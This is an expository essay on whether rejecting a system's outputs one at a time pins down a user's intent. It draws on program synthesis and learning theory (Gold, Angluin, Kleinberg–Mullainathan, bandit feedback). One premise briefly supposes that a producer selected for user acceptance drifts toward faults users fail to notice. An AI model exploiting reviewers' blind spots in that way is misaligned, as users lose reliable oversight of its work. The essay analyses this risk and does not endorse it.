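# Can Intent Be Pinned Down by Rejecting Outputs One at a Time?

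## The rejection loop and the argument that it converges

In a rejection loop, a system proposes an output, a person accepts or rejects it, and each rejection leads to another proposal. One example is telling a chatbot to try again until a draft seems right. The person doesn't have to describe the result in full first, which is appealing because people can often tell that a result is wrong even when they could not have said beforehand what would make it right. The loop may end with what the person intended, or only with something they failed to reject.

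In the loop, a producer proposes outputs and a user judges them. The producer may be a program synthesizer (software that builds programs from a partial description of what they should do), a recommender or a language model. The user may be a person or a stand-in for that person, such as a second model acting as a critic. Research on program synthesis has long used this pairing. *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (Jha and Seshia, 2015) describes a dialogue in which a learner proposes programs and an "oracle" answers queries about them. The oracle is usually software, but sometimes a human user.

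The rejection loop has recently become common in software development. In "vibe coding", a term Andrej Karpathy introduced in early 2025, a developer describes a program in ordinary language and a language model writes it, often without the developer reading the code line by line. Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues (2026) reviewed 266 sources in *Vibe Coding in Software Development* and found a recurring cycle of generation, evaluation and revision. In strict vibe coding, the developer accepts or rejects code mainly by how it behaves when run.

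The practice is spreading quickly, at least among early adopters. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who chose to share logs of their work with coding agents, which are language models that edit files and run commands. Within eight months, the share of sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the committed code rose from under 20% to over 50%. In sessions with Anthropic's agent Claude Code, users interrupted or objected on about half of their turns, while the agent stopped to ask for clarification on about 3%. So users usually have to notice for themselves when the agent has misunderstood. *Programming by Chat* (Tang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in 74,998 messages from 899 developers, who tended to refine outputs step by step instead of describing the whole task at the start.

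### Removing duplicates

A small request shows what the loop settles and what it leaves unsettled. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) considers a user who asks a language model to remove duplicates from a list of integers. Given [1,2,3,2,4], the user might want to keep one copy of each number, which gives [1,2,3,4], or to remove every number that occurs more than once, which gives [1,3,4]. A typical model writes a program for the first reading. The example comes from HumanEval, a widely used set of Python programming problems. *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* (Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2023) points out that the programmer there intends the second reading, although the written description fits both.

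Suppose the user wants the second reading and the producer shows [1,2,3,4]. The user rejects it, which rules out the program that keeps the first copy of each number and any other program that returns [1,2,3,4] for this list. A program that keeps the last copy of each number is still possible, because it would return [1,3,2,4]. The producer then tries deleting every repeated number and shows [1,3,4], which the user accepts. If only one answer can be right for this list, the acceptance also rules out the program that keeps the last copy.

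At least two programs still fit both judgments. One deletes every number that appears more than once and keeps the rest in their original order, while the other deletes the same numbers and sorts the rest. Both return [1,3,4] for [1,2,3,2,4], because 1, 3 and 4 are already in ascending order. For [4,2,3,2,1], the first program returns [4,3,1] and the second returns [1,3,4].

| Program | Output for [1,2,3,2,4] | Output for [4,2,3,2,1] | Fits both judgments? |
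|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the first copy of each number | [1,2,3,4] | [4,2,3,1] | No |
| Keep the last copy of each number | [1,3,2,4] | [4,3,2,1] | No |
| Delete repeated numbers, keep the order | [1,3,4] | [4,3,1] | Yes |
| Delete repeated numbers, then sort | [1,3,4] | [1,3,4] | Yes |

*Information-theoretic User Interaction* (2020) calls an input like [4,2,3,2,1] a distinguishing input because two programs that agree with everything the user has said so far give different outputs on it. Until someone tries such a list, the user can't tell which of the two programs they have accepted.

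### Intent and the candidates for it

We can start by treating the user's intent as a fixed rule that sorts outputs into right and wrong. More than one program may be right. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) gives the example of a user who wants to copy a code repository with git. A program that reinstalls git on a machine that already has it does unnecessary work, but the user may well find it acceptable. Similarly, a user who does not care about order would accept either of the two programs left in the table. The paper also distinguishes the intent from the user's description of it, which may be incomplete.

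A candidate intent is one possible version of what the user wants. Learning theory calls it a hypothesis or a concept. Each program in the table stands for one: the rule that an output is right if it matches what that program returns. The remaining candidates are those consistent with every judgment so far. Let H be the set of candidate intents that the producer can represent, and let c be the user's actual intent, so that c(x) is 1 if the output x is right and 0 if it is wrong. (An output counts together with the input it answers.) The remaining candidates are then

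V = { h in H : h(x) = c(x) for every output x that the user has judged }.

Tom Mitchell's textbook *Machine Learning* (1997) calls this set the "version space" in the chapter *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering*. Each further judgment either shrinks V or leaves it unchanged. Mitchell's running example starts with 973 possible rules for the days on which a friend enjoys a water sport. Labelling four days, three good and one bad, leaves six rules.

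Lahiri, Fakhoury and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization*, turned this elimination into a working procedure for language models. The model writes a batch of candidate programs and a batch of tests, each pairing an input with a proposed output. The user answers "yes", "no" or "undefined" to one test at a time. A "no" deletes every program that returns the rejected output for that input, a "yes" deletes every program that returns anything else, and "undefined" deletes nothing. If the user answers correctly, the procedure never deletes a correct program. The result is always a subset of the first batch, possibly an empty one.

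The producer's prior determines which candidate it tries first. The prior is whatever the producer favours before any feedback on the task, because of its design or earlier training. It is why a typical model begins by keeping one copy of each number. It also determines whether the producer keeps the original order or sorts after the user has accepted [1,3,4] and stopped giving feedback.

### Kinds of "no"

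A bare rejection is a "no" to one output, with no reason, correction or better example. A critique is a rejection that says what is wrong, for instance that the 2 should have been removed entirely. *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (Li, Jiang and Li, 2026) models intent as a set of hidden constraints, and a critique as pointing to a constraint that the output violated. But a producer that misreads the critique may rule out valid solutions.

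A counterexample is a specific case on which a proposed rule or program gives the wrong result. *Satisfiability and Synthesis Modulo Oracles* (2021) describes a query for counterexamples, in which the producer submits a function and the oracle returns an input on which that function behaves incorrectly, if it can find one. For a user who wants the original order, [4,2,3,2,1] is a counterexample to the sorting program. But the user has to come across that list, or somebody has to supply it.

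### Reaching the intent, or an output that nobody rejected

People who rely on rejection loops often assume that the loop reaches the intent. *LiveAsset* (2026), which presents a system that learns lasting requirements from users' corrections, states this assumption directly: "Successive results and corrections progressively reveal the user's expectations". Alternatively, the loop may end without reaching the intent, simply because the user stopped objecting.

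*Interactive Program Synthesis* (Le, Raza and colleagues, 2017) describes both stopping points. In the standard arrangement, the user keeps adding constraints until satisfied with the program "or its behavior on the known inputs". The paper's example is FlashFill, a Microsoft Excel feature that works out a text transformation from a few examples and applies it to the rest of a column. If the spreadsheet is short, the user can check every row, and it hardly matters which program produced them. If it is long, checking every row becomes cumbersome or impossible. The paper cites John Walkenbach, known for his Excel textbooks, who expected many users to look at a few filled cells "and just assume that it worked".

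Walkenbach was worried about false acceptance, in which the user accepts an output that does not fit the intent. This can happen even with a short list. Suppose the user wants to keep the original order, and the output for [4,2,3,2,1] is [1,3,4]. The user may see that the 2s are gone and accept the output without noticing that the order has changed.

The loop can also serve the user well without finding out what the user wants. Identification means settling on the correct candidate intent, while valid generation means producing only outputs that fit the intent, whether or not the producer has identified it. If the user only supplies lists in ascending order, the two surviving programs will give the same output for every list, so the producer can keep giving right answers even though nothing shows which program is correct. Mitchell observes the same of partly learned concepts: when all the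 remaining candidates classify a new case the same way, the learner can classify it as confidently as if only one candidate were left. "Convergence" can therefore mean more than one thing, and an argument that proves it in one sense may not prove it in another.

### The five premises

The argument that the loop reaches the intent starts from the idea that every correct judgment removes wrong candidates and keeps the right one. A patient user should therefore end up with a producer whose outputs fit the intent, including outputs the user never inspects. This argument rests on five premises.

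1. *The rejections rule out enough.* If candidates remain that differ in ways the user cares about, the judgments so far give the producer no reason to follow the right one.
2. *The producer fills what the rejections leave open as the user would.* A user makes a limited number of judgments, while a program may face any number of inputs, so the prior has to settle the rest, and it cannot settle it correctly if the intent lies outside what the producer can represent.
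3. *The user rejects all and only the outputs that miss the intent.* A fault that the user overlooks can end the loop on a wrong output, and a mistaken "no" to a right output strikes the true intent from the remaining candidates.
4. *The producer is not selected for passing unnoticed faults.* If training or repeated choice favours whatever users accept, an output with a hidden fault does as well as a sound one, and the producer can drift towards the faults that users are worst at seeing.
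5. *The intent stays fixed.* Judgments from different moments narrow down a single set of candidates only if they all answer to the same rule.

The premises depend on one another. If the user's judgments ruled out everything except the intent, the producer's prior would not matter; the less they rule out, the more the result depends on that prior. If the user never erred, there would be no unnoticed faults for training to favour. The fourth premise covers users who are right most of the time. Their occasional lapses would do limited harm if the producer's faults fell at random, but could do a great deal if selection made faults more likely where the user fails to notice them.

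The textbook version of the argument assumes less. In *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering*, the elimination procedure moves towards the correct hypothesis if the labels contain no errors and some hypothesis in H describes the target correctly. Jha and Seshia likewise assume a sound oracle, meaning one that answers every query correctly. Mitchell shows that if a single good day in the water-sport example is mislabelled, the procedure is certain to discard the true rule and may detect the problem only much later, when no candidate is left.

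But unlike most producers in a rejection loop, Mitchell's learner keeps track of all the remaining candidates, so it can report how much is still undecided and detect that it has finished when only one is left. A user choosing among a language model's drafts sees one at a time and has no such count. The user will say "yes" whether the loop has found the intent or has only run out of visible faults, and can't tell which has happened.

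## Three things convergence can mean

A rejection loop can converge in three senses. If c is the intent and h is the producer's current candidate for it, identification means that h = c from some point on. Valid generation means that, from some point on, c(x) = 1 for every new output x. In the third sense, the user stops rejecting outputs, which puts no condition on c because it describes only what the user did.

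Identification leads to valid generation if the producer takes its outputs from the candidate it has identified. Valid generation then ends the rejections if the user never rejects a right output. Neither implication holds in reverse. A producer that only ever receives sorted lists can give right outputs without identifying the intent, and a user may stop rejecting outputs because they have stopped checking them.

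Another question is whether the producer can know that it has finished. Learning theory treats this separately, and a learner can settle permanently on the right answer without being able to know that it has.

### Identification in the limit

Mark Gold gave identification its standard definition in 1967. In this field a "language" is any set of strings, so it can represent a candidate intent as the set of all outputs the user would count as right. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, describe Gold's model as a game. An adversary picks a language from a countable collection, meaning one whose members can be put in a list, possibly an endless one. It then presents the language's strings one by one, in any order, eventually including each of them. After each string the learner guesses the language, but nobody tells it whether the guess was right. The learner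 identifies the language in the limit if, after some finite number of steps, all its guesses are right.

The definition doesn't limit how long the learner can take to settle on the right answer. Suppose there are two candidates, the set of all strings and the set of strings of even length. The learner can guess "even" until a string of odd length appears and then switch, which identifies the target in either case. But however many strings of even length have arrived, the next may have odd length, so the learner never knows that "even" is its final answer.

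For many collections no strategy works. Kleinberg and Mullainathan use sets of evenly spaced integers, some with a smallest member and some running endlessly in both directions. The adversary lists −1, 0, 1, 2 and so on. The learner must at some point guess "all integers from −1 up", because that is the target if the list continues this way. The adversary then adds −2 and continues upwards until the learner guesses "all integers from −2 up", then adds −3, and so on. If this continues forever, the adversary lists every integer, so the target is the set of all integers and the learner guesses wrong infinitely often. Gold proved that identification also fails for the regular languages, the sets of strings that machines with a fixed number of states can recognise.

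Learning from correct examples alone is difficult because they can contradict a candidate that is too narrow but never one that is too broad. Gold also considered a learner that receives every string, labeled as belonging to the target or not. This learner can guess the first candidate on the list that agrees with all the labels so far. Only finitely many wrong candidates come before the correct one, and each disagrees with it about some string. Once the labels for those strings have arrived, the learner guesses the correct candidate from then on.

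### Learning by erasing

There is a separate literature on keeping the first survivor. *Learning by Erasing* (Lange, Wiehagen and Zeugmann, 1996) studies learners that only delete candidates. The learner's guess is always the first candidate on the list that it has not deleted, and the learner succeeds if that guess eventually stops changing and is correct. The paper describes two ways this can happen. The learner may find a solution, prove it correct and stop, or its "favored candidate" may be correct and stay in place without anyone being sure of it. The paper gives writing computer programs as an example of the second.

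Such a learner can succeed while infinitely many wrong candidates remain. One of the paper's examples has the candidates {0}, {0,1}, {0,1,2} and so on. If the target is {0,1,2}, the examples 1 and 2 rule out the first two candidates and leave the right one at the front. Every larger set also contains all the examples, so no example ever rules one out. The learner is right only because the list puts smaller sets first, so the order of the list acts as its prior. If the list began with the set of all natural numbers, a learner that deleted only contradicted candidates would never get past that set.

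That learner works from correct examples. In a rejection loop, the user judges the producer's own outputs, so the loop misses the opposite kind of error. Suppose the producer works through the outputs of its favoured candidate one at a time and deletes the candidate at the first rejection. It will delete a candidate that allows something the user would reject when it reaches that output, but it will keep a candidate that is too narrow, because the user never rejects any of that candidate's outputs.

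The loop therefore settles on the first candidate whose outputs the user would all accept, even if they make up only part of the intent. This takes finitely many rejections, because the correct candidate is on the candidate list and the producer never deletes it. The process guarantees valid generation but not identification. For instance, a user who doesn't mind whether results are sorted may get a producer that always keeps the original order, without ever establishing that sorted results are also acceptable. The argument assumes that the intent is on the candidate list and that the user judges every output correctly.

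### Valid output without identification

Kleinberg and Mullainathan ask less of the learner than Gold did. At each step, the learner only has to output a string that is in the target language and has not yet appeared among the examples. They prove that a single algorithm eventually does this without error for every countable collection of languages, as long as each language is infinite (otherwise the learner would run out of new strings).

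For sets of evenly spaced integers, generation can be easy even when identification is impossible. Suppose the learner has seen 3 and 9. The spacing must divide 6, and every candidate set continues upwards forever, so 15, 21, 27 and so on all belong to the target. The learner can keep producing these numbers without determining whether the spacing is 1, 2, 3 or 6, or whether the set has a smallest member. The general algorithm keeps a sequence of provisional languages that fit the examples and refines the sequence as more examples arrive. It may never identify the true language, and it may end up generating from an increasingly sparse part of that language.

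This theorem doesn't show that rejection works, because nobody judges what the learner produces. The learner sees correct examples and cannot ask whether a string belongs to the target. In a rejection loop, the only correct examples are the outputs the user has accepted, so the producer has to come up with each one itself, and even twenty rejected drafts provide none.

A model that generates only valid strings may also lack the variety many users want. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, point out that a model that only ever outputs "I am a language model" never states a falsehood. They ask when a model can produce only valid strings and still have breadth, meaning that it covers the whole target language. For a large class of models, this is impossible for most collections if the model learns from correct examples alone, but it becomes possible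 for every countable collection if the model also gets negative examples, which are strings from outside the target. In a rejection loop, however, a lack of breadth is hard to reject because each output can be fine on its own, as when someone asks for story ideas and gets a sound but similar one each time.

### When acceptances run out

A long run of acceptances can still end in a rejection. *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* (Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold, 2026) gives an example with two candidate languages that share exactly n strings. While the adversary presents only shared strings, a producer can safely output shared strings too. After n steps none are left, so the producer has to choose a string that belongs to only one of the languages, and the adversary can make that choice wrong. If n is a million, the producer makes its first and only mistake after a million correct outputs.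 A user judging those outputs could reasonably have concluded long before then that the loop had converged.

"No longer rejected" can describe the past or predict that no future output will be rejected. The prediction may be more than a user needs. *No-Regret Language Generation* (2026) describes a collection for which no generator can guarantee that it will eventually stop making mistakes, although the candidate outputs come in blocks with at most one invalid item each. The paper therefore counts invalid outputs up to a chosen time. A user with a few hundred files to process may care more about that count than about whether an error ever occurs later.

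### Detecting wrong outputs

Even if the producer never identifies the intent, it would help to know whether its outputs are valid. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) ask when a detector can determine this. Let K be the target language and G the set of the producer's possible outputs. The detector can check whether any given item is in G, and it must eventually decide correctly whether all of G is in K. If K is the even numbers, a producer of multiples of 4 passes, but a producer of multiples of 3 fails because some of its outputs are odd.

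Given only correct examples, a detector exists for a countable collection exactly when identification in the limit is possible. A learner that has identified K can serve as a detector by comparing G with K item by item. Conversely, a detector lets Gold's learner rule out candidates that are too broad, which correct examples alone can't do. The examples eventually contradict every candidate that leaves out part of the target. The learner can then run the detector on each remaining candidate, treating it as a producer's output set, to check whether it contains anything outside K. The first candidate that passes both tests is the target.

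Labelled negative examples remove the obstacle for every countable collection. The detector declares the producer sound until it sees an item labelled "wrong" that is in G, and then declares it faulty. If G contains a wrong item, its label eventually arrives and the verdict is correct from then on. If G contains none, the verdict is always correct.

This assumes a great deal of labelling. In the formal definition, every item in the domain eventually receives a correct label, whether or not the producer would ever output it. For the task of removing duplicates, that means every pairing of a list with a possible answer. The proof needs labels only for items in G, which is closer to what a rejection loop provides. But a program that accepts any list has infinitely many possible outputs, and nothing limits how long it takes for the first faulty one to appear. Karbasi and colleagues leave open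 how many negative examples reliable detection needs, and whether detection still works when some labels are wrong. They see the result as theoretical support for training on human feedback. It shows that negative examples carry information that correct examples lack, but not that a practical number of them is enough.

The detector's verdict of "faulty" is final, since one wrong item proves it, but a verdict of "sound" is always provisional, because a faulty producer also receives it until its fault comes up. *Why Code, Why Now* (2026) makes the general point that a learner with one-sided feedback can keep improving but can never determine that it has converged, because nothing ever confirms that it is correct.

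### Being right, settling and certifying

*Query Feedback and Teaching for Stable and Certifiable Language Generation* (Mansouri, Pour and colleagues, 2026) separates three demands on a producer. The first is that, from some point on, everything it might output fits the target. The second, stability, also requires the set of things it might output to stop changing, a condition that *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) studies as well. The third, certifiability, requires the producer to announce at some point that its outputs are right. For the announcement to be sound, everything the producer might output must fit every remaining candidate, since any of them could be the target. If the producer learns from correct examples alone, each demand is strictly harder to meet than the one before.

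Suppose a user accepts every positive whole number except one, and the producer has to learn from correct examples. It can guess that the forbidden number is the smallest one it hasn't seen. Once every number smaller than the forbidden one has appeared, the guess is right and stays right. The producer has then identified the intent, but it can't be sure that it has. After a thousand different examples, any other number could still be the forbidden one, so the producer can be sure only of the thousand it has already seen. If it can also ask the user about one number at a time, it knows which number is forbidden as soon as the user says "no".

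Now suppose the user might not forbid any number. From correct examples alone, the producer can still be right eventually by outputting larger and larger numbers, which will pass the forbidden number if there is one. But it can't settle on one set of outputs. Whenever it seems to have settled, the adversary can hold back a number from that set until the producer drops it, then present that number and hold back another.

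Yes/no questions restore stability. The producer starts by assuming that the user accepts everything, asks about 1, 2, 3 and so on, and changes its candidate only after a "no". If the user does accept every number, the producer's candidate is correct from the start and every answer is "yes". The producer can still never certify that it is right, because the next number might be the forbidden one.

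| What the user might want | Feedback | Eventually right? | Settles? | Identifies the intent? | Can certify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All numbers but one | Correct examples | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| All numbers but one | Examples and yes/no answers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| All numbers, or all but one | Correct examples | Yes | No | No | No |
| All numbers, or all but one | Examples and yes/no answers | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

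Mansouri and colleagues prove that part of this pattern holds generally. With yes/no answers, any collection that allows valid generation also allows stable generation, and every countable collection of infinite languages allows both. Certification remains harder, since they find a collection that a learner can identify from correct examples alone but that no producer can certify, even with yes/no answers. The producer in their setting also has more help than in an ordinary rejection loop, because it can ask about any item, receives a stream of correct examples, and always gets truthful answers.

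When the collection is finite, the learner could in principle also know it has converged by counting examples, because Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that some fixed number of distinct examples is always enough for it to generate correctly from then on. But *On the Sample Complexity of Language Generation in the Limit* (Butoi and Cotterell, 2026) shows that no general method can calculate a sufficient number for context-free languages, a class that includes the basic syntax of many programming languages. Allowing a fixed number of truthful yes/no answers does not change this.

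### Approximately right

A user might reasonably settle for less than certainty. In *Queries and Concept Learning*, Angluin (1988) compares exact identification with a weaker standard that Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. In exact identification, the learner gives one final answer, which must be the target itself. Under Valiant's standard, the learner sees correctly labeled cases drawn at random from some probability distribution. Its answer may differ from the target, but the probability that a random case falls in one and not the other must be at most ε. The learner must achieve this with probability at least 1 − δ. Such an answer is called "probably approximately correct".

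Angluin suggests random testing when an expert can't reliably say whether a whole rule is correct. The expert instead checks the rule on q random cases. If the rule is wrong on more than a fraction ε of cases, it passes every check with probability at most (1 − ε)^q. With 30 checks, a rule that fails on more than 10% of cases passes them all at most about 4% of the time. This gives the user of a rejection loop a limited way of knowing whether the rule is right, but only if the cases are a random sample of those that matter, which the first few rows of a spreadsheet usually aren't.

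Angluin's example of a single-item target shows what this standard measures. The target is one unknown binary string x of length n, so there are 2^n candidates. The learner draws random labelled strings. If one of them is x, the learner outputs {x} and is exactly right. If all of them are negative, it outputs {y}, where y is any string it has not drawn.

This counts as success under Valiant's standard. A string with probability above ε/2 escapes all q draws with probability at most (1 − ε/2)^q, which is no more than e^(−qε/2). There are at most 2^n such strings, so the chance that any of them escapes is at most 2^n e^(−qε/2). That is no greater than δ when

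q ≥ (2/ε)(n ln 2 + ln(1/δ)).

So with probability at least 1 − δ, every string that never appeared has probability at most ε/2. If neither x nor y appeared, the sets {x} and {y} differ only on those two strings, whose combined probability is at most ε.

For n = 20, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, 338 samples are enough. There are 1,048,576 candidates, and 338 negative samples rule out at most 338 of them. If every string is equally likely to be the target, the chance that y is the target is below one in a million.

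Suppose the string is the code to a door, and y is a code the user has never rejected because nobody has tried it. When used to filter codes, the rule "reject everything except y" gives the same verdict as the user on almost every code anyone is likely to try, since nearly all of them are wrong. When used to produce codes, it can only output y, which almost certainly doesn't open the door. Valiant's standard weights errors by how often cases appear in the random sample, whereas valid generation depends on what the producer outputs. The answer {y} therefore succeeds as an approximation but almost certainly fails both as identification and as valid generation.

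## How much a bare rejection rules out

The argument for convergence first requires the user's rejections to rule out enough candidate intents. A bare "no" rules out exactly those intents under which the output would have been right. It therefore removes most of the remaining candidates if the output would have been right under most of them, but only one if it would have been right under only one.

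Information theory gives a way to measure this. Suppose the remaining candidates are equally likely, the user judges correctly, and a fraction q of the candidates would count the output as right. A "no" then has probability 1 − q. An answer with probability p carries −log2 p bits of information, so the rejection carries

−log2(1 − q) bits.

Each bit of information halves the number of candidates. In the duplicate-removal example, if the four programs in the table are equally likely, rejecting [1,2,3,4] rules out one of them and provides about 0.42 bits.

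Suppose a user wants a slide deck in which ten features, such as page numbers, can each be on or off. The user accepts only one combination and rejects all the others without comment. There are 1,024 combinations, so the first "no" removes just one of them and carries about 0.0014 bits of information. The producer learns only that at least one of the ten features is wrong. Removing half the combinations takes 512 rejections, and in the worst case it takes 1,023 to leave only the right one. Ten questions such as "Should there be page numbers?" would be enough, because each answer halves the set.

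Lecture slides from the University of Liège illustrate the same difference with two games. In "sixty-three", a player can find a number from 0 to 63 with six questions that each halve the possibilities. In "submarine", a player searches an eight-by-eight grid for a submarine that occupies one square. Both games have 64 possibilities, but the first miss in "submarine" has probability 63/64 and carries only about 0.023 bits, while a hit on the first try would carry six bits.

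A rejection can also be very informative. If nine-tenths of the remaining candidates would have allowed the output, a "no" removes them and carries 3.3 bits. But such a "no" is unlikely, and the average answer, counting acceptances, carries less than half a bit. A yes/no answer averages at most one bit, and only when half the candidates would allow the output. In the slide deck example, the producer has no output that would split the candidates in half, because each combination is right under exactly one candidate.

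### Angluin's lower bound

No order of guessing avoids the worst case. Angluin proves this with an adversary that answers the learner's questions without choosing a target in advance. The candidates are the 2^n sets {x} from her single-item example, where x is a binary string of length n. The adversary keeps a set S of the strings it has not yet ruled out.

Whenever the learner asks whether a string x is right, or proposes {x} as the target, the adversary says "no" and removes x from S. As long as S contains at least two strings, any of them could be the target, so the learner can't be sure of its answer. Each question removes at most one string, so the learner needs 2^n − 1 questions to reduce S to a single string. For n = 10, that is the 1,023 rejections in the slide deck example.

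When the adversary rejects a proposal {x}, it also gives a counterexample, but the counterexample is x itself, which the proposal wrongly includes, so it adds no information to the "no". The learner could end the search at once by asking instead whether {x} includes everything in the target. A "no" would then have to come with a string in the target that {x} leaves out, and the only such string is the right one.

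Angluin extends the bound to candidates that overlap. If there are N candidates and every pair shares the same set of outputs, identifying the target can still take N − 1 questions. For instance, every candidate might allow plain text and one special format that no other candidate allows. The producer can satisfy the user indefinitely with plain text, but may need N − 1 attempts to find out which special format the user also likes.

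### Majority vote

Angluin also describes a strategy that needs only about log2 N proposals. The learner proposes a whole rule instead of a single output. The rule accepts an output if more than half of the remaining candidates accept it. If the rule is wrong, the user supplies a counterexample. At least half of the remaining candidates misclassify it, so the learner can delete them. With 1,024 candidates, ten proposals are enough.

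For the slide deck, the majority rule is initially that no combination is right, because only one of the 1,024 candidates allows any given combination. Angluin (1990) points out in *Negative Results for Equivalence Queries* that the only possible counterexample to such a rule is the right answer. The producer therefore finishes after one proposal, but only because the user has supplied the correct combination as the counterexample. With a bare "no", the producer would learn only that some combination is right, which it already knew.

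The strategy also depends on being free to propose a rule that is not one of the candidates. If the producer had to propose one of the 1,024 combinations, the adversary could keep returning that combination as the counterexample. *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited* (Braverman, Livni and colleagues, 2026) shows that this worst case also requires unhelpful counterexamples. A wrong proposal differs from the right answer on exactly two cases, the wrong combination and the right one. If the user picks one of the two at random, half of the counterexamples reveal the answer, and the search takes a small constant number of rounds on average. In a rejection loop, though, the user comments on the output they have just seen, so the counterexample is always the uninformative one.

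Proposing a rule from outside the candidate set can also produce nonsense. Suppose three candidates rank A, B and C in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. Most put A above B, most put B above C, and most put C above A, so following the majority on each pair doesn't produce a ranking. Braverman and colleagues compare this to a hallucination that a user would naturally reject.

For richer rules, even counterexamples may not be enough. Angluin's 1990 paper considers rules that are finite automata, which are machines with a fixed number of states. An adversary can choose counterexamples that each rule out very few candidates, so the number of proposals needed grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the automaton. Yes/no questions about single strings also fail on their own, because an automaton may accept only one string, which the learner would have to find by guessing. But a learner that can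 both propose automata and ask about single strings succeeds in polynomial time.

### Being told only "wrong"

A producer usually handles many related cases, so what it learns from one may help with the next. Learning theorists model this as a sequence of predictions. At each step the learner sees a case and chooses one of k labels. With full information it then sees the correct label, whereas with "bandit feedback" it learns only whether its choice was right. The name comes from gambling on slot machines, where a player sees only the payout of the machine they chose.

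*The price of bandit information in multiclass online classification* (Daniely and Halbertal, 2013) compares the mistakes a learner makes when it sees the correct label after each guess with those it makes under bandit feedback, which shows only whether the guess was right. If some candidate is exactly right, bandit feedback multiplies the best achievable number of mistakes by at most 8k log k, where k is the number of labels. For some sets of candidates, it multiplies that number by at least (k − 1)/2. One such set contains every possible assignment of labels to cases, so nothing learned about one case helps with another. A learner that sees the correct label makes at most one mistake per case. Under bandit feedback, the learner has to try labels until it finds the right one, which takes (k − 1)/2 mistakes on average if the label is random.

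*Bandit-Feedback Online Multiclass Classification* (Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues, 2024) narrows the gap between these bounds. It proves that, if the learner can make random choices, bandit feedback raises the optimal number of mistakes by at most a factor proportional to k compared with full feedback. Earlier work had already shown that this factor can be proportional to k log k for learners that can't randomize. The 2024 paper also studies a learner that follows the advice of n experts, the best of whom is wrong up to r times. If the adversary can adapt to the learner's choices, the optimal number of mistakes is proportional to k(log_k n + r), so each error by the best expert can add about k mistakes.

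With two labels, hearing only "wrong" causes no extra mistakes, because "not A" means "B". With 101 labels, the lower bound is already 50 times as many mistakes as when the learner is told the correct label. A language model's "labels" are all the texts it could write, so their number is astronomically large unless something narrows the choice. Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David (2026) exclude feedback that consists only of right or wrong from *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* because they consider it "very weak". An adversary can make the learner fail repeatedly on the same case.

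Braverman and colleagues study a form of this feedback that resembles how companies revise deployed language models. A user finds a case that the current model gets wrong and flags it without giving a correction. The number of revisions needed is at most proportional to d·k·log k, where d measures the complexity of the candidate set, and some sets need that many. If the user also gives the correct label, the number is proportional to d.

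Random guessing among k labels finds the correct one only once in k attempts on average. *PAC Learning with Bandit Feedback* (Hanneke, Meng and colleagues, 2026) improves on this by narrowing the choices. Its learner guesses at random from all k labels until it can predict a list about half as long that usually contains the right one. It then guesses only from that list, halves it again, and continues until one label is left. The number of guesses needed depends much less on k than on how many labels for each case the other cases can't rule out, which may be as few as five out of a thousand.

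A learner can need even fewer questions if it can ask about several labels at once. In *PAC Learning with Query Feedback*, Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026) let the learner ask whether the right label belongs to a chosen set. They give the example of a doctor who has to find out which species of bacteria caused an infection. If each drug works against a known group of species, a failed treatment rules out the whole group. To separate m possible labels, a learner that can ask about only one label at a time needs m − 1 questions, while well-chosen sets can reduce this to about log2 m. For 1,024 labels, that is a reduction from 1,023 questions to ten.

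### Seeing correct examples instead

Kleinberg and colleagues study a learner that outputs a string at each step and then sees a new correct one, but gets no feedback on its own outputs. They prove that if there are N candidate languages, all of them infinite, the learner can limit itself to log2 N mistakes in total, rounded down. For some collections of languages, no learner can guarantee fewer.

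The method gives every candidate a starting weight of 1. For each unseen string, the learner adds up the weights of the candidates that contain it, then outputs the string with the greatest total. When the correct example arrives, the learner gives weight zero to every candidate that lacks it and doubles the weight of every candidate that contains it but not the learner's output.

The total weight never rises. The learner could have output the correct example, so the candidates that contain the string it chose must weigh at least as much as those that contain the example. Leaving aside the candidates that contain both, those that contain only the learner's string weigh at least as much as those that contain only the example. The first group loses all its weight and the second group's weight doubles, so the loss is at least as large as the gain. The target's weight doubles with each mistake,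 so after m mistakes it is 2^m. This can't exceed the total weight, which is at most N, so m is at most log2 N.

Suppose a user accepts only numbers that leave one particular remainder when divided by 1,024. Each bare rejection rules out one remainder, so finding the right one can take 1,023 rejections, while a single correct example is enough to identify it.

The advantage remains even when the list of candidates is infinite. Kleinberg and colleagues give earlier candidates larger starting weights and limit the number of mistakes to about 3 log2 i when the i-th candidate is the correct one. If the millionth candidate is correct, their method makes at most 60 mistakes, whereas a producer that works through the list and drops one candidate at each "no" could need 999,999 rejections. But their method can make its last mistake later than other methods do.

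Correct examples are not always better feedback than rejections. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) describes a task with three possible labels, where each case has two correct labels. Under all but one of the candidates, label 1 is always correct, along with either 2 or 3 depending on the case. Under the remaining candidate, 2 and 3 are always correct and 1 never is.

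A learner needs to propose label 1 only once. If the user says "yes", it can always answer 1, and if the user says "no", it can always answer 2. But a demonstrator who gives only correct answers might never show label 1, and then the learner can't tell whether 1 is acceptable or reliably choose between 2 and 3 in new cases. In this task a "no" removes every candidate but one, so the learner gets more from it than from any number of such demonstrations.

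### Learning from "not this class"

The most encouraging result for bare rejection comes from image classification. A "complementary label" names one class that an image does not belong to, such as "not a 3" for a handwritten digit. Ishida, Niu and colleagues (2017) prove in *Learning from Complementary Labels* that a learner can estimate a classifier's ordinary error from such labels alone. As the number of labels grows, the learned classifier approaches the best one available to the learner.

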